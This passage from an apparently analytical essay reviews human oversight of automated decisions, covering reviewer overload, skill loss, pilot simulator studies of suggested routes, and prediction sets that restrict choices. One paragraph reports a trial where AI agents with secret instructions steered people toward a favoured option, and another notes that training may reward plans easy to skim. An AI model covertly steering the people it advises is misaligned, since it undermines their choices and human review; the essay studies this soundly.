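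Overload is also hard for an office to notice, because it knows only about the errors its reviewers find. At the 5 per cent error rate, those 600 cases contain 30 errors. Reviewers who catch 60 per cent of them record 18. If exhaustion lowers the catch rate to 20 per cent, they record only 6, and the model appears to have improved although it makes as many errors as before.

Hiring more reviewers helps for a while, but Naito shows that if the reviewing load grows by a fixed percentage a year and staff grow by a fixed number, the load always eventually exceeds what the staff can review. If the load grows by 30 per cent a year and staff numbers don't otherwise grow, doubling the number of reviewers delays that point by 2.6 years. These growth rates are assumptions, and the argument applies to places where anyone can send in more material, such as patent offices and courts. A hospital with a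 steady number of patients may keep up.

Time spent reviewing one case also delays the others. *Queue & AI* (2026) works out the risk of error below which a draft isn't worth reviewing, given how much the delay harms everyone behind it in the queue. That threshold rises as delay becomes more harmful. This is sensible for an office that can't hire anyone, but it means the office reviews the smallest share of drafts when it is busiest.

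More time does not help a reviewer catch an error they share with the system. Suppose 30 of the model's 50 mistakes come from an out-of-date income record, and the caseworker relies on the same record. The caseworker can now catch only 60 per cent of the other 20 mistakes, which leaves 38 uncaught. Adding the 38 spoiled answers brings the total to 76 wrong decisions. A second reviewer who uses the same record helps little. Together the two would miss 33 of the 50 errors, compared with 8 if they made their mistakes independently. Gan and Gan point out that a second AI model used as a checker can fail in the same way. Phoning the claimant would help more than adding a second reviewer or a second model.

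Less obviously, the system can also be the reviewer's main source when it both selects the options and argues for them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which is about AI companies handing work to their own agents, cites a trial in which AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option. The people they were helping chose that option 86 per cent of the time. How much of that was due to steering depends on how often people would have chosen the option anyway, but their review didn't give much protection.

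### What a correction requires

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) breaks the reviewer's job into parts. To spot a problem, a person needs to have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To correct the problem, the person needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and there has to be an action that works in the circumstances. If authority, skill and willingness count as one condition, there are five in all, and giving a caseworker more authority improves only that one. If each condition held in 90 per cent of the cases where the AI is wrong, independently of the others, the reviewer would correct only 59 per cent of those cases. The 90 per cent is invented, but the example shows how someone can be good at every part of the job and still leave about four errors in ten uncorrected.

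The framework also separates oversight of single cases from "systemic" oversight, in which developers or managers look for patterns across many cases. Someone could find the bad income record through systemic oversight. Each case looks fine to a person who sees only that file, but a manager might notice that successful appeals keep coming from claimants whose data came from the same source.

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, a stricter test than whether somebody was present. They applied a template based on the framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they identified the risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other. That's useful to know before a system goes live, but an exercise on paper can't show that harm went down.

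### Choosing how much to automate

Parasuraman and colleagues evaluate a design first by how it affects the person's mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. Their secondary criteria are reliability and the consequences of wrong decisions.

Reliability comes second even when lives are at stake, because a reliability figure describes only the machine (*e* in the formula above), and the outcome also depends on *d* and *f*. A designer who looks only at *e* may choose a slightly more accurate system that leaves the operator much worse at catching the remaining errors.

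For the same reason, they are more cautious about automating the choice of an action than the gathering of information when the risk is high. An operator given well-organised data still has to compare the options, which helps them understand the situation. If the system supplies an answer instead, the operator can accept it without comparing anything, and is then less prepared to notice an error or take over. A wrong choice can also lead directly to a wrong action. When little is at stake, these problems matter less and more automation is acceptable.

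This caution is right as a general rule, but it helps only if the operator can see information beyond what the machine has gathered, and the table in the Hamburg case gave pilots no way to do that.

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of the agency's design standard, allows a function to be automated only if this improves the system's performance without reducing human involvement, awareness of the situation or human performance. Taken literally, this rule would forbid most automation, including an emergency landing system designed to work without the pilot. The rule works better if it is read as requiring designers to justify any of these reductions.

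### The skill to take over

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation erodes operators' skill, which the discussion so far has taken for granted in reviewers. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, where designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires abilities that people keep only by doing the work. A practised operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, but one who has spent years watching a screen may overshoot and then be unable to tell whether the strange readings come from the fault or from the attempt to fix it. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive up to half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone summoned by an alarm has no time to do this, and usually faces a harder situation than normal.

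Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even motivated people can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. When a computer weighs more factors than the operator can, and does so faster, the operator can't follow how it reaches a decision and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". If the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it's unclear why human judgement should decide when the computer is wrong.

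A person who chooses between alternatives is better off than a plant operator watching dials, because choosing gives them at least some practice. Bainbridge thought advice also had drawbacks, because people who follow it react more slowly than people who work out the steps themselves, and get no practice at thinking the problem through. But "impossible" is too strong for this kind of work, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. For example, a pilot who couldn't rank forty airports in a minute can still realise that Hanover will be crowded.

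Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks in many steps. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". The person using an agent has to approve one step after another while also trying to get something done, and eventually stops reading the requests. They add a danger that Bainbridge's plants didn't have, which is that training may favour plans that are easy to skim rather than easy to check, because developers often train AI systems on people's approval and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly. This loop is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it, and some of the paper's evidence on skill is self-reported. The paper responds to the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by noting that a search engine returns something to read while an agent asks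 for permission to act. That difference is real, but it doesn't prove that people can't adapt.

The slogan also conflates several problems. Gan and Gan distinguish a reviewer who hasn't followed the current situation, one who defers to the machine and one whose skills have faded. A briefing may help the first reviewer but won't restore the third reviewer's skills.

In their own model of faded competence, an organisation has an automated checker that sometimes fails, and it pays for staff practice and training. The better the checker, the less extra human skill adds while the checker works, so the organisation cuts back on practice even though it bears the full cost of every error. In a simulation, replacing a weak checker with a strong one raises the share of errors detected from 86.8 to 99.3 per cent while the checker works. When the checker first fails, staff who had the weak one detect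 75.0 per cent of errors, compared with 21.5 per cent for staff who had the strong one. The gap shrinks to 6 points after ten periods of rebuilding skills.

Over a long history, the organisation with the better checker misses 8.8 per cent of errors, against 15.0 per cent for the other. It does worse only during interruptions, when it misses 41.3 per cent against 23.0. Skill loss is therefore a reason to limit automation mainly where work has to continue during a failure, as in a control room, and less so where work can wait, as in a benefits office that can postpone reassessments for a week.

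Promising to retrain people when the need arises doesn't solve this. If staff lose a tenth of their ability in each period and new training takes four periods to have an effect, the organisation must start with about 37 per cent more ability than the minimum it can accept. Some regulators require people to stay in practice. According to Gan and Gan, a licensed reactor operator in the US has to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter, and an operator who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before resuming. The EU's AI Act requires competent overseers but doesn't specify how they should stay competent once a machine does the routine work.

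### Conditions for holding automation back

Several recent proposals try to turn such concerns into rules. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists properties to consider before delegating a task, including its stakes, whether it is reversible and how easily someone can verify the result. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about software security, adds the time available and whether an opponent can shape the inputs. It treats reversibility as the most important property, because "reversibility converts an error into a cost". These are design proposals, so their agreement is better evidence of what engineers worry about than of what works. Together with the arithmetic above, they suggest five conditions that an organisation can test for.

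| Condition | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| Nobody can undo the harm | Reverse some decisions as an exercise. Record how long it takes, what it costs and what harm remains |
| The system works outside the conditions of its tests | Compare current cases with the test cases, and score the system again on a fresh sample |
| There is too little time | Time a competent person's unhurried check, and compare it with the time before the decision takes effect |
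| The reviewer has no independent information | List what the reviewer can consult that the system neither used nor produced |
| The reviewer can't detect the errors | Plant known errors among real cases. Count how many the reviewer catches and how many right answers the reviewer spoils |

The last test needs more cases than one might expect, because even 100 wrong and 100 right cases give a sensitivity score with a standard error of about 0.25 at the settings Gan and Gan use. A reviewer who scores 2.0 might therefore have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.5. The test must include right cases, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything gets a perfect score. It also covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant, so it would have left out the missing traffic data unless somebody had already realised that the data was missing.

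No single condition determines whether automation should be limited. A user may never notice a spelling checker's mistakes, but the consequences are minor. Surgery is irreversible, but a surgeon may have plenty of time and a clear view of what a robot is about to do. The danger arises when harm is irreversible and any of the other four conditions also holds, because the organisation then can't count on review to stop an error and can't repair the harm afterwards. In that situation the system should gather and display information and leave people to come up with the options, unless it has been shown to work well without a reviewer.

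*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI, proposes a similar rule. It restricts AI where an error would have serious consequences and the output is hard to verify, or where the system is unproven on that type of task. A system starts as unproven on every new type of task, however capable it is elsewhere, and gains autonomy only through its record at lower levels of autonomy. This is slow, but it directly addresses use outside tested conditions. *When Not to Automate* (2026) adds practical questions, such as whether a manual backup exists and how many hours of downtime the organisation can tolerate.

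A failed test shows that review isn't a safeguard, but people might still do worse without the system. If caseworkers working alone got 80 of the 1,000 cases wrong, the reviewed system's 58 errors would be an improvement, and withdrawing it would hurt more claimants than it protected. The pattern of errors also matters. Fifty caseworkers tend to make different mistakes, while a model can in a single week make the same mistake about everyone with an unusual work history.

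### When waiting is the danger

Some harms happen before anyone can review a decision. Bainbridge gives the example of a pressurised-water reactor that can fail within seconds and without warning. A person can't react in time, so the plant needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. Bainbridge concludes that nobody should build the plant if engineers can't provide that response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

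Here the shortage of time, which counted against automation in the table, counts in its favour. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is right, *B* the harm from waiting when it is right and *A* the harm from acting when it is false. If a person would always arrive too late to help, acting at once is better when

$$pB > (1-p)A$$

Suppose a flood alarm that automatically shuts down a water pump is right 30 per cent of the time. Automatic shutdown makes sense if the flood would be at least 2.3 times as bad as a needless shutdown. The pump for a garden pond can easily be shut down on those terms, but a hospital's pump may need to keep running. The reversibility test therefore has to consider whether the effects of both acting and waiting can be undone.

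The source of the time pressure also matters. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares the time before a decision must take effect with the time a competent person needs to review it. When there is too little time for review, nobody can approve each action, and the choice is between letting the system act and not automating. This argument is convincing when physics sets the deadline. But the reviewer with 48 seconds per case is short of time because the office gave one person 600 cases, and the office could hire another reviewer or let the cases wait. Treating this shortage like a physical deadline would let any employer justify full automation by cutting staff.

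Even in a real emergency, a second sensor can provide the independent information that a reviewer has no time to look for. Testers can also plant false alarms before the system goes into service. Designers can often split the action in two. A bank's program might automatically freeze a suspicious transfer for an hour, since that is easy to undo, and let an employee decide whether to close the account.

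## Simulator experiments with pilots and dispatchers

Most of the catch rates used so far were made up. Researchers can measure real ones in a simulation, because they can plant a bad recommendation and count how many people follow it without endangering anyone. Aviation researchers have done this since the early 1990s, and some also recorded how people arrived at the wrong choice.

### One planning tool in three versions

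*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) reports a test of a program that helps a crew change an aircraft's route in flight, for example to avoid a storm. The participants were thirty airline pilots who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. A longer report on the same experiment, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, gives the full counts.

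All the pilots had the same maps of storms, winds and turbulence, and the program calculated the fuel and arrival time for any route on the screen. Ten pilots used each of three versions, which differed in where the routes came from:

- **Sketching only.** The pilot drew a route by clicking on one waypoint after another.
- **Route on request.** The pilot could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask for the shortest route within them.
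- **Automatic suggestion.** The pilot had both of those tools, but the program also displayed a route as soon as the case began. It chose one with no forecast turbulence or precipitation.

After about 90 minutes of training, each pilot worked through four cases while thinking aloud. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group made each choice.

| Choice | Sketching only | Route on request | Automatic suggestion |
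|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: took the program's route, one of several reasonable ones | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 2: took a slower route that used more fuel | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Case 3: took the poor route between two storms | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 4: went north, as the program suggested | 5 | 5 | 7 |

### A route between two storms

In case 3, the aircraft has just left Cheyenne, Wyoming, for San Antonio, Texas, and thunderstorms are scattered along the way. Some reach 43,000 feet, but the aircraft can't fly above 33,000. The program automatically suggests an eastern route between two large, severe storms. Summer storms in Texas are volatile, so these two could grow and close the gap. The program doesn't account for this because it treats the forecast as certain. If the pilot allows light turbulence and light precipitation, the program finds a western route, which the researchers considered much more reasonable.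 They chose this case because the automatic suggestion was bad, but they based the weather on real data.

Four of the ten pilots with the automatic suggestion chose the eastern route, compared with one of the ten who could only sketch. From this, Smith and colleagues claim that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The ratio is weak evidence because the groups were so small. If the design made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 30 per cent of the time, by Fisher's exact test. Six of the ten pilots with the automatic suggestion rejected the eastern route, a catch rate of 60 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent.

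Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic suggestion examined routes in more than one direction, compared with five of the sketchers and three of those who could request a route. The suggestion itself seems to have counted as one direction, which slightly favors the automatic group, but almost all of them still worked out an alternative. The ratio is therefore not explained simply by pilots trusting the computer and looking no further.

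Several pilots then made the same mistake. They displayed a western route, checked it for turbulence, and found moderate turbulence at some altitudes over the last third of the flight. They rejected it for that reason alone, saw no other plausible route, and accepted the program's suggestion. But the program had selected the eastern route because it had no forecast turbulence, so a comparison based on forecast turbulence was bound to favor it. The suggestion's weakness was that the forecast might be wrong, and these pilots showed no sign of considering that.

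The western route was still possible despite the turbulence. One pilot who could request routes got the same eastern suggestion, drew a western alternative and also found moderate turbulence near the end. This pilot raised the altitude of that stretch to avoid the turbulence and chose the western route.

Layton and colleagues therefore call "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. An airline that blamed overreliance might tell its pilots always to compare the suggestion with an alternative, but most of these pilots had already done that. It would be more useful to tell them to ask what could go wrong with the suggested route. At least one pilot who accepted the suggestion said in the debriefing that the western route was better. That pilot evidently knew enough to reject the suggestion, although the debriefing may have hinted at the answer.

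Case 1 shows how the design can direct a pilot's attention. All 30 pilots went north around a line of storms, and 18 of the 20 who could get a route from the program took the one it offered. Most of them judged it on the national map. The ten sketchers had to choose each leg themselves, so they zoomed in and saw that one leg of the most direct northern route passed close to the forecast storm. Six of them chose a route farther from it. The difference between the groups is statistically significant, though none of the routes was bad. The researchers hadn't predicted it for this case, and they admit that they, like the pilots with the automatic version, had overlooked the uncertainty in the weather.

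But sketching didn't always make pilots careful. The only sketcher who chose the eastern route in case 3 had received no suggestion. This pilot picked each waypoint by judging which next leg looked better, never compared the eastern and western routes as a whole, and ended up between the two storms. Another sketcher went east around the entire storm system and used 24 per cent more fuel than the western route needed.

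### Mistakes without a suggestion

In case 2, a line of storms blocks the way from Oakland, California, to Joliet, Illinois. The detours to the north and south are almost equally long, but there are tailwinds to the north and headwinds to the south. Four of the ten sketchers went south, but only one of the other 20 pilots did. The southern route took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 per cent more fuel. Three sketchers never opened the wind map, and some pilots in the study didn't know how to read it.

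The program gave better advice here, though perhaps partly by luck. It searched for the shortest route within the limits, so it may have picked north because that detour was slightly shorter. Of the ten pilots who could request a route, nine went north, but only three looked at the winds. Most of the nine had accepted a good route without checking what made it good, a habit that can cause harm when the program is wrong.

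Across cases 2 and 3, the sketchers chose five slow or poor routes, and each of the other groups chose four. The totals are similar, but the errors differ in severity. Four of the sketchers' five errors added a few minutes and used some extra fuel, while all four in the automatic group put the aircraft between two severe storms. The researchers also chose the cases, so the totals don't show how often each problem arises on real flights. If the program's route were dangerous on one flight in a thousand, the automatic version could save fuel on most of the others and still be the least safe of the three versions.

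Case 4 shows why a rejected suggestion should not automatically count as a mistake. A single storm near Dallas was drifting northeast, and the program suggested passing to the north. Ten of the 30 pilots went south instead, which took three minutes longer and used about 2 per cent more fuel but kept them away from the storm's path. Layton and colleagues consider both choices acceptable, because pilots can reasonably disagree about how much a safety margin is worth. An airline that counted these ten overrides as errors would be measuring how closely pilots followed the program's suggestions.

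The researchers' main proposal is that the program show the best route in each direction, so that the pilot has to compare them. They didn't test this, and they warn that pilots might still fixate on the routes offered and miss a better one. The three airports marked in the Hamburg diversion carried the same risk.

### The repeat with dispatchers

Airline dispatchers plan flights from the ground. In Popular Science's *Alaska Airlines is using artificial intelligence to craft flight plans*, an Alaska Airlines pilot says the dispatcher and captain share legal responsibility for every flight. A follow-up report with almost the same title as the 1994 paper, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, describes an identical experiment with 27 dispatchers.

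Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) reported on the pilots and dispatchers together in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*. They found that a suggestion made early in a person's own evaluation can change how that person assesses the situation and judges the alternatives. Including dispatchers makes it less likely that the effect is peculiar to pilots, but they used the same program, so the result isn't evidence about other tasks or other software.

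The program is also old and ran on a Macintosh from around 1990. A modern one could account for the uncertainty of a forecast, which would remove the fault in case 3. Dispatchers still use this kind of program. Aerospace America describes Flyways, AI software that suggests new routes to dispatchers as new data arrive. It often offers routes that they might not have considered, which could have helped the sketchers in case 2.

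Flyways prompts dispatchers for a reason when they reject a suggestion, which is a good way to find factors missing from the software. But it also learns from the suggestions they accept, and a dispatcher may accept one only because the alternative failed on one criterion. Software that learned from case 3 in this way would have counted four pilots' choices as approval of a route between two storms.

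Better software might also make pilots less critical, because they would see fewer errors. But people who use a tool every day may learn its weaknesses, which these pilots had little chance to do in a three-hour session. The experiment can't show which effect would be stronger.

### A suggested route or a plain map

In *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022) had eight helicopter pilots fly between targets in a simulator at Delft University of Technology, avoiding bad weather on limited fuel. Each pilot used three displays. The first was a map that showed only the helicopter, the targets and the weather. The second added a single suggested route. The third showed every point at which the pilot could turn once and still reach the target safely, with ellipses marking the extra distance.

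The researchers built two surprises into the courses. In one, the shortest route passed through a gap between two areas of bad weather, but it needed two turns and the software considered only routes with one. In the other, a new area of bad weather appeared on the map, but the software ignored it and suggested a route through it. Each pilot met both surprises with each display, for a total of 16 situations per display.

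| Pilots (out of 8) who chose the best route | Plain map | Suggested route | Feasible turning points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between two weather areas | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| New weather area | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Total out of 16 | 14 | 6 | 14 |

The suggestion made the pilots' performance worse, since the same pilots did much better with a plain map that gave them less information. They did no better with the display of feasible turning points than with the plain map, so on these results a designer could have done just as well by leaving the suggestion out. Pilots found the display hard to learn and said it took a lot of work. They might do better with it after more training, and newer interfaces that show evidence without a recommendation use the same basic idea.

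Eight pilots is a very small sample, even though each one tried every display. The difference for the gap is statistically significant, but the difference for the new weather area is not significant once the researchers correct for running several tests.

The Delft experiment's definition of the best route is also open to question. It counted flying between two areas of bad weather as correct, although flying between two storms was the wrong choice in case 3. The Delft weather areas were circles with fixed edges, so the gap couldn't close, and a pilot who went around both areas out of caution would have counted as wrong. But caution doesn't explain the difference between the displays, because all eight pilots used the gap when they had the plain map.

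None of the pilots followed the suggested route into the new weather area. Four kept to the suggested side and added a detour, although going around the other side was shorter. They noticed the obvious danger but still let the suggestion determine the direction. The longer way around used more fuel. With the suggestion, three of the seven pilots whose fuel estimates the researchers could use wrongly believed they had enough for that leg, and all three had gone the longer way. No pilot made that mistake on the same leg with the plain map.

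The suggestion did help when it was sound. On the course without a new weather area, pilots with the suggestion never overestimated how far their fuel would take them over the whole course. Pilots made this error four times with the plain map and five times with the feasible turning points.

The pilots preferred the suggested route overall and rated it highly even for the situations with new weather, where it was plainly wrong. Friesen and colleagues suggest that convenience may be one reason, since a helicopter pilot has both hands on the controls and even a flawed route provides a starting point. Many pilots also didn't realise they had missed a better route. An organisation that chose the system its operators liked best would therefore have picked the one that led to the worst decisions in this experiment. User feedback can still show what is awkward or slow, but people can't report an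 option they never noticed.

### Displays that state the problem or command an action

In Sarter and Schroeder's *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated landing approaches with icing, which gives a pilot less time to compare options. Nine pilots had no decision aid, nine had a status display that showed the problem, and nine had a command display that showed what to do.

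The aid represented a "smart icing system", which Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) describe as measuring how ice affects the aircraft's performance and control during flight, so that the whole aircraft works as an ice sensor. The experimenters made the aid's information accurate on some approaches and inaccurate on others.

Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the ice, but with inaccurate information they did worse than pilots who had no aid. The harm was particularly large with the command display and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. The greater harm from the command display fits the caution of Parasuraman and colleagues about automating the choice of an action. A status display leaves that choice to the pilot, but it is only a partial safeguard because a wrong diagnosis also made pilots perform worse.

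Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Each group had nine pilots, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. Requiring perfect reliability is also too strict as a general rule. If accurate commands help no more than accurate status reports, even rare errors count against commands, because wrong commands do more harm than wrong status reports. But if a pilot has only seconds to act, a correct command may help much more than a correct diagnosis. A command display could then be the better choice if its errors are rare enough for the gains to outweigh the harm.

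## Experiments in which the AI restricts the choice

The pilots and dispatchers in those simulators could always reject the program's suggestion. Other researchers have tested a stricter setup, in which people must choose from a short list made by an AI system. This stops people from rejecting good advice, but it also prevents them from choosing the right answer when it isn't on the list.

### Building a prediction set

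In most of these experiments the short list is a prediction set, which contains the right answer with a probability that the designer chooses. Designers usually build it with a method called conformal prediction. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, give the example of a doctor who judges skin conditions from photographs that patients send in. Suppose the doctor's clinic wants lists that include the right condition 95 per cent of the time. It has 99 past cases with a known diagnosis, none of which the model saw in training. With invented numbers, the steps are these:

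1. For each past case, the model gives every possible condition a probability. The clinic takes the probability of the condition that turned out to be right and subtracts it from 1. The resulting score is high when the right answer looked unlikely to the model.
2. The clinic sorts the 99 scores and takes the 95th smallest as its threshold. Suppose this is 0.90.
3. For a new patient, the clinic scores every condition in the same way and keeps those that score 0.90 or less. These are the conditions to which the model gives a probability of at least 10 per cent.

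If the model gives eczema 55 per cent, psoriasis 30 per cent and melanoma 6 per cent, the list consists of eczema and psoriasis. In general, with *n* past cases and an accepted failure rate $\alpha$, the list for a case *x* is

$$C(x) = \{\, y : 1 - \hat{p}(y \mid x) \le \hat{q} \,\}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the model's probability and $\hat{q}$ is the score in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, when the past scores run from smallest to largest.

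The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new case is like the old ones, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the 99 old scores. It therefore has a 95 per cent chance of being among the lowest 95, which puts the right answer on the list. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the lists are then longer.

All of this assumes that new cases resemble past ones so closely that shuffling them together would make no difference. A new disease or a different camera can break that assumption. Hullman and colleagues also stress that the 95 per cent is an average over many cases and establishes nothing definite about an individual patient. A clinic could average 95 per cent with 97 per cent on 900 common cases and only 77 per cent on 100 rare ones.

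### What a compulsory list gains and loses

Suppose a person working alone gets 70 per cent of cases right. A system supplies lists that contain the right answer 95 per cent of the time, and the person picks the right answer 85 per cent of the time when the list includes it. If the person must choose from the list, accuracy is 0.95 × 0.85, or about 81 per cent.

In the other 5 per cent of cases, the person can't choose the right answer. If the person alone would have got 60 per cent of those right, the system causes errors in 3 per cent of all cases. These errors are counterfactual harm, which isn't visible in the overall gain in accuracy.

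| Per 1,000 cases | Right answer on the list (950) | Right answer left out (50) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right when working alone | 670 | 30 | 700 |
| Person right when choosing from the list | about 808 | 0 | about 808 |

The list adds about 138 right answers in the first column and removes 30 in the second, which raises accuracy by 11 points. This is a net benefit if all mistakes are equally bad. But if the 30 new mistakes are on average more than 4.6 times as bad as the 138 that the list prevents, the list does more harm than good.

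Letting people choose options outside the list could correct some of the 30 cases, but it would also let them abandon correct choices in some of the 808. If they did so in 3.7 per cent of the 808, they would lose the benefit of correcting all 30. Reviewers who correct a model likewise improve accuracy only if they fix more errors than they introduce.

### The picture experiment

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested whether people choose well when they can pick an answer outside the AI's list. They recruited 2,751 people online, who gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 photographs. The photographs were noisy enough that people sometimes failed to recognise the subject, and the correct answer was always one of 16 labels, such as bear, oven or truck. People alone were right 76.0 per cent of the time, and the image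 classifier that supplied the lists was right 84.8 per cent.

In the strict version, participants had to pick a label from the list. The lenient version added an option called "Other", which opened up the remaining labels. The researchers calibrated the lists on 120 of the pictures and collected answers for every list the method could then produce, to compare the two versions at many list lengths. The strict version gave higher accuracy at every setting worth using.

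To explain the result, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez counted two kinds of answer in the lenient version. Correct answers when the list lacked the right label were consistently rarer than wrong answers when the list contained it. This fits the arithmetic above, but it doesn't prove that people misused "Other". Some of the wrong answers were probably labels chosen from the list, a mistake people could also have made in the strict version. The difference in overall accuracy is better evidence.

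A designer still has to choose how long the lists should be. When the right label was on the list, people found it more often if the list was shorter, except with very easy pictures. But a shorter list is more likely to leave the right label out, and the best balance depends on how people choose. With 120 calibration pictures there are only 120 different thresholds, and the obvious method is to try each one on people and drop those that do worst.

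Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found a faster way to search for the best threshold, which determines how long the list is. They assume that someone who picks the right answer from a list would also have picked it from any shorter list that still contains it, and that someone who fails would also have failed with a longer list. By testing the middle threshold first, they can infer the outcome for at least half of the others from one person's answer. One pass through all 120 thresholds then takes about seven answers. Further passes eliminate the thresholds with clearly worse results.

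This tuning is possible because somebody knows what each picture shows. A benefits office may discover a wrong decision only if the claimant appeals, so it would have to investigate a sample of cases thoroughly before it could tune its lists this way.

### The wildfire game

Many real decisions come in a series, where each choice changes the next situation. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) studied such decisions with a game in which 1,600 participants fought a forest fire. The forest is a grid of 100 tiles. At each step the player puts out one burning tile, and then the fire spreads at random to some nearby healthy tiles. The score is the number of healthy tiles left at the end.

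A neural network trained on the game rates every burning tile. The system lets the player choose only tiles rated close enough to the best one, and fades out the rest. A number from 0 to 1 sets how far below the best rating a tile can be. At 0 the player can choose only the highest-rated tile, and at 1 the player can choose any burning tile, without help.

At the best setting, players did 29.65 per cent better than people who played alone and 2.31 per cent better than the AI alone. The measure is roughly the number of tiles lost to the fire, so these figures imply that the AI alone would have lost about 28 per cent fewer tiles than people alone. Human choice added less than two percentage points to that improvement. The result still shows complementarity, since person and AI together did better than either alone, and the difference is statistically significant.

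The best results came at a setting of around 0.1, where people chose among tiles with ratings close to the AI's highest. To find such a setting efficiently, Straitouri and colleagues devised a search that splits the range in half, tests the middle of each half, discards the parts with clearly worse results and splits the rest again. They also add a small random amount to the rating of every tile except the highest-rated one, so that a slight change in the setting changes the average result only slightly. The result at one setting can therefore be used to estimate the results at nearby settings.

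The range of settings includes both full automation and leaving the person free to choose any option, so the best setting can't do worse on average than either the AI or the person alone. This holds only while the real task remains similar to the one used for tuning.

Players in the game either had a limited choice or had no help from the AI. None of them could see which tiles the AI preferred and still choose others, so the game doesn't show that the prohibition itself was necessary. Only the picture experiment compares a compulsory list with an optional one.

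### Putting a cap on counterfactual harm

Tuning a system for average accuracy doesn't limit how often it leads people to make errors they would have avoided on their own. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) presents a method for limiting this counterfactual harm. Nobody can observe the harm directly, because the same person can't see the same case for the first time both with and without the system's list of alternatives, so the method estimates it from answers that people gave without the system.

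The designer takes *n* past cases and, for each possible setting, counts the cases in which the person was right and the list would have left that answer out. If there are *k* of them, the setting is acceptable when

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \text{cap}$$

With 120 past cases, a cap of 5 per cent allows a setting up to five such cases, and a cap of 1 per cent allows none. The designer can then choose the most accurate setting within the cap. Nobody has to use the system to produce these figures, so the designer can reject a harmful setting before it hurts anyone.

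The count is correct only under counterfactual monotonicity, the same assumption that speeds up the search in the picture experiment. It implies that a person who would choose correctly alone would also choose correctly from any list that includes the right answer. No experiment can confirm this, because nobody can observe the same person making the same decision both with and without the list. The Delft helicopter experiment gives some reason to doubt it. All the pilots used a gap in the weather when they had a plain map, but a suggested route led most of them away from it. The pilots received a single recommendation rather than a list, but they could still have chosen the gap.

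A weaker assumption, interventional monotonicity, is that people are on average at least as accurate with a shorter list that contains the right answer. Researchers can test this, and it held for the pictures that weren't too easy. But it gives only a range for the harm. The lower end is the count described above, and the upper end adds every case in which the person was wrong without the list and the list contained the right answer. The harm could be that high because an average doesn't identify individuals, so the people who fail with the list could all be people who would have succeeded without it.

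In the invented example, the harm would be between 3 and 31 per cent, and the real range was about as unhelpful. For one classifier, the upper end was about 23 per cent at every setting, even when the list included every label and so restricted nothing. That is roughly how often people were wrong on their own. A designer who accepts only the assumption that experiments can test therefore couldn't have certified that the harm was at most 5 per cent.

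Under the stronger assumption, every setting that restricted people's choices caused some harm. On the noisiest pictures, the most accurate settings exceeded a 1 per cent cap on harm, so a designer who kept to the cap had to give up some accuracy. On clearer pictures, there was almost no conflict between accuracy and the cap. Straitouri and colleagues count every wrong answer as equally harmful and control only the average, so a system could stay under its cap while most of the harm fell on one small group.

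### Letting the person go first

*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the person first proposes a list of answers, and the AI then removes unlikely ones and adds likely ones the person missed. The AI uses one threshold for the person's answers and another for additions, so a designer can limit how often it removes a correct answer from the person's list. The resulting list is better, but someone still has to choose from it.

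The same group then tested a version with people in *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026). Fifty participants counted shapes in a cluttered picture shown for one second. Each gave a range of three neighbouring numbers, saw the AI's list, looked at the picture again for half a second and revised the range. They could ignore the AI completely.

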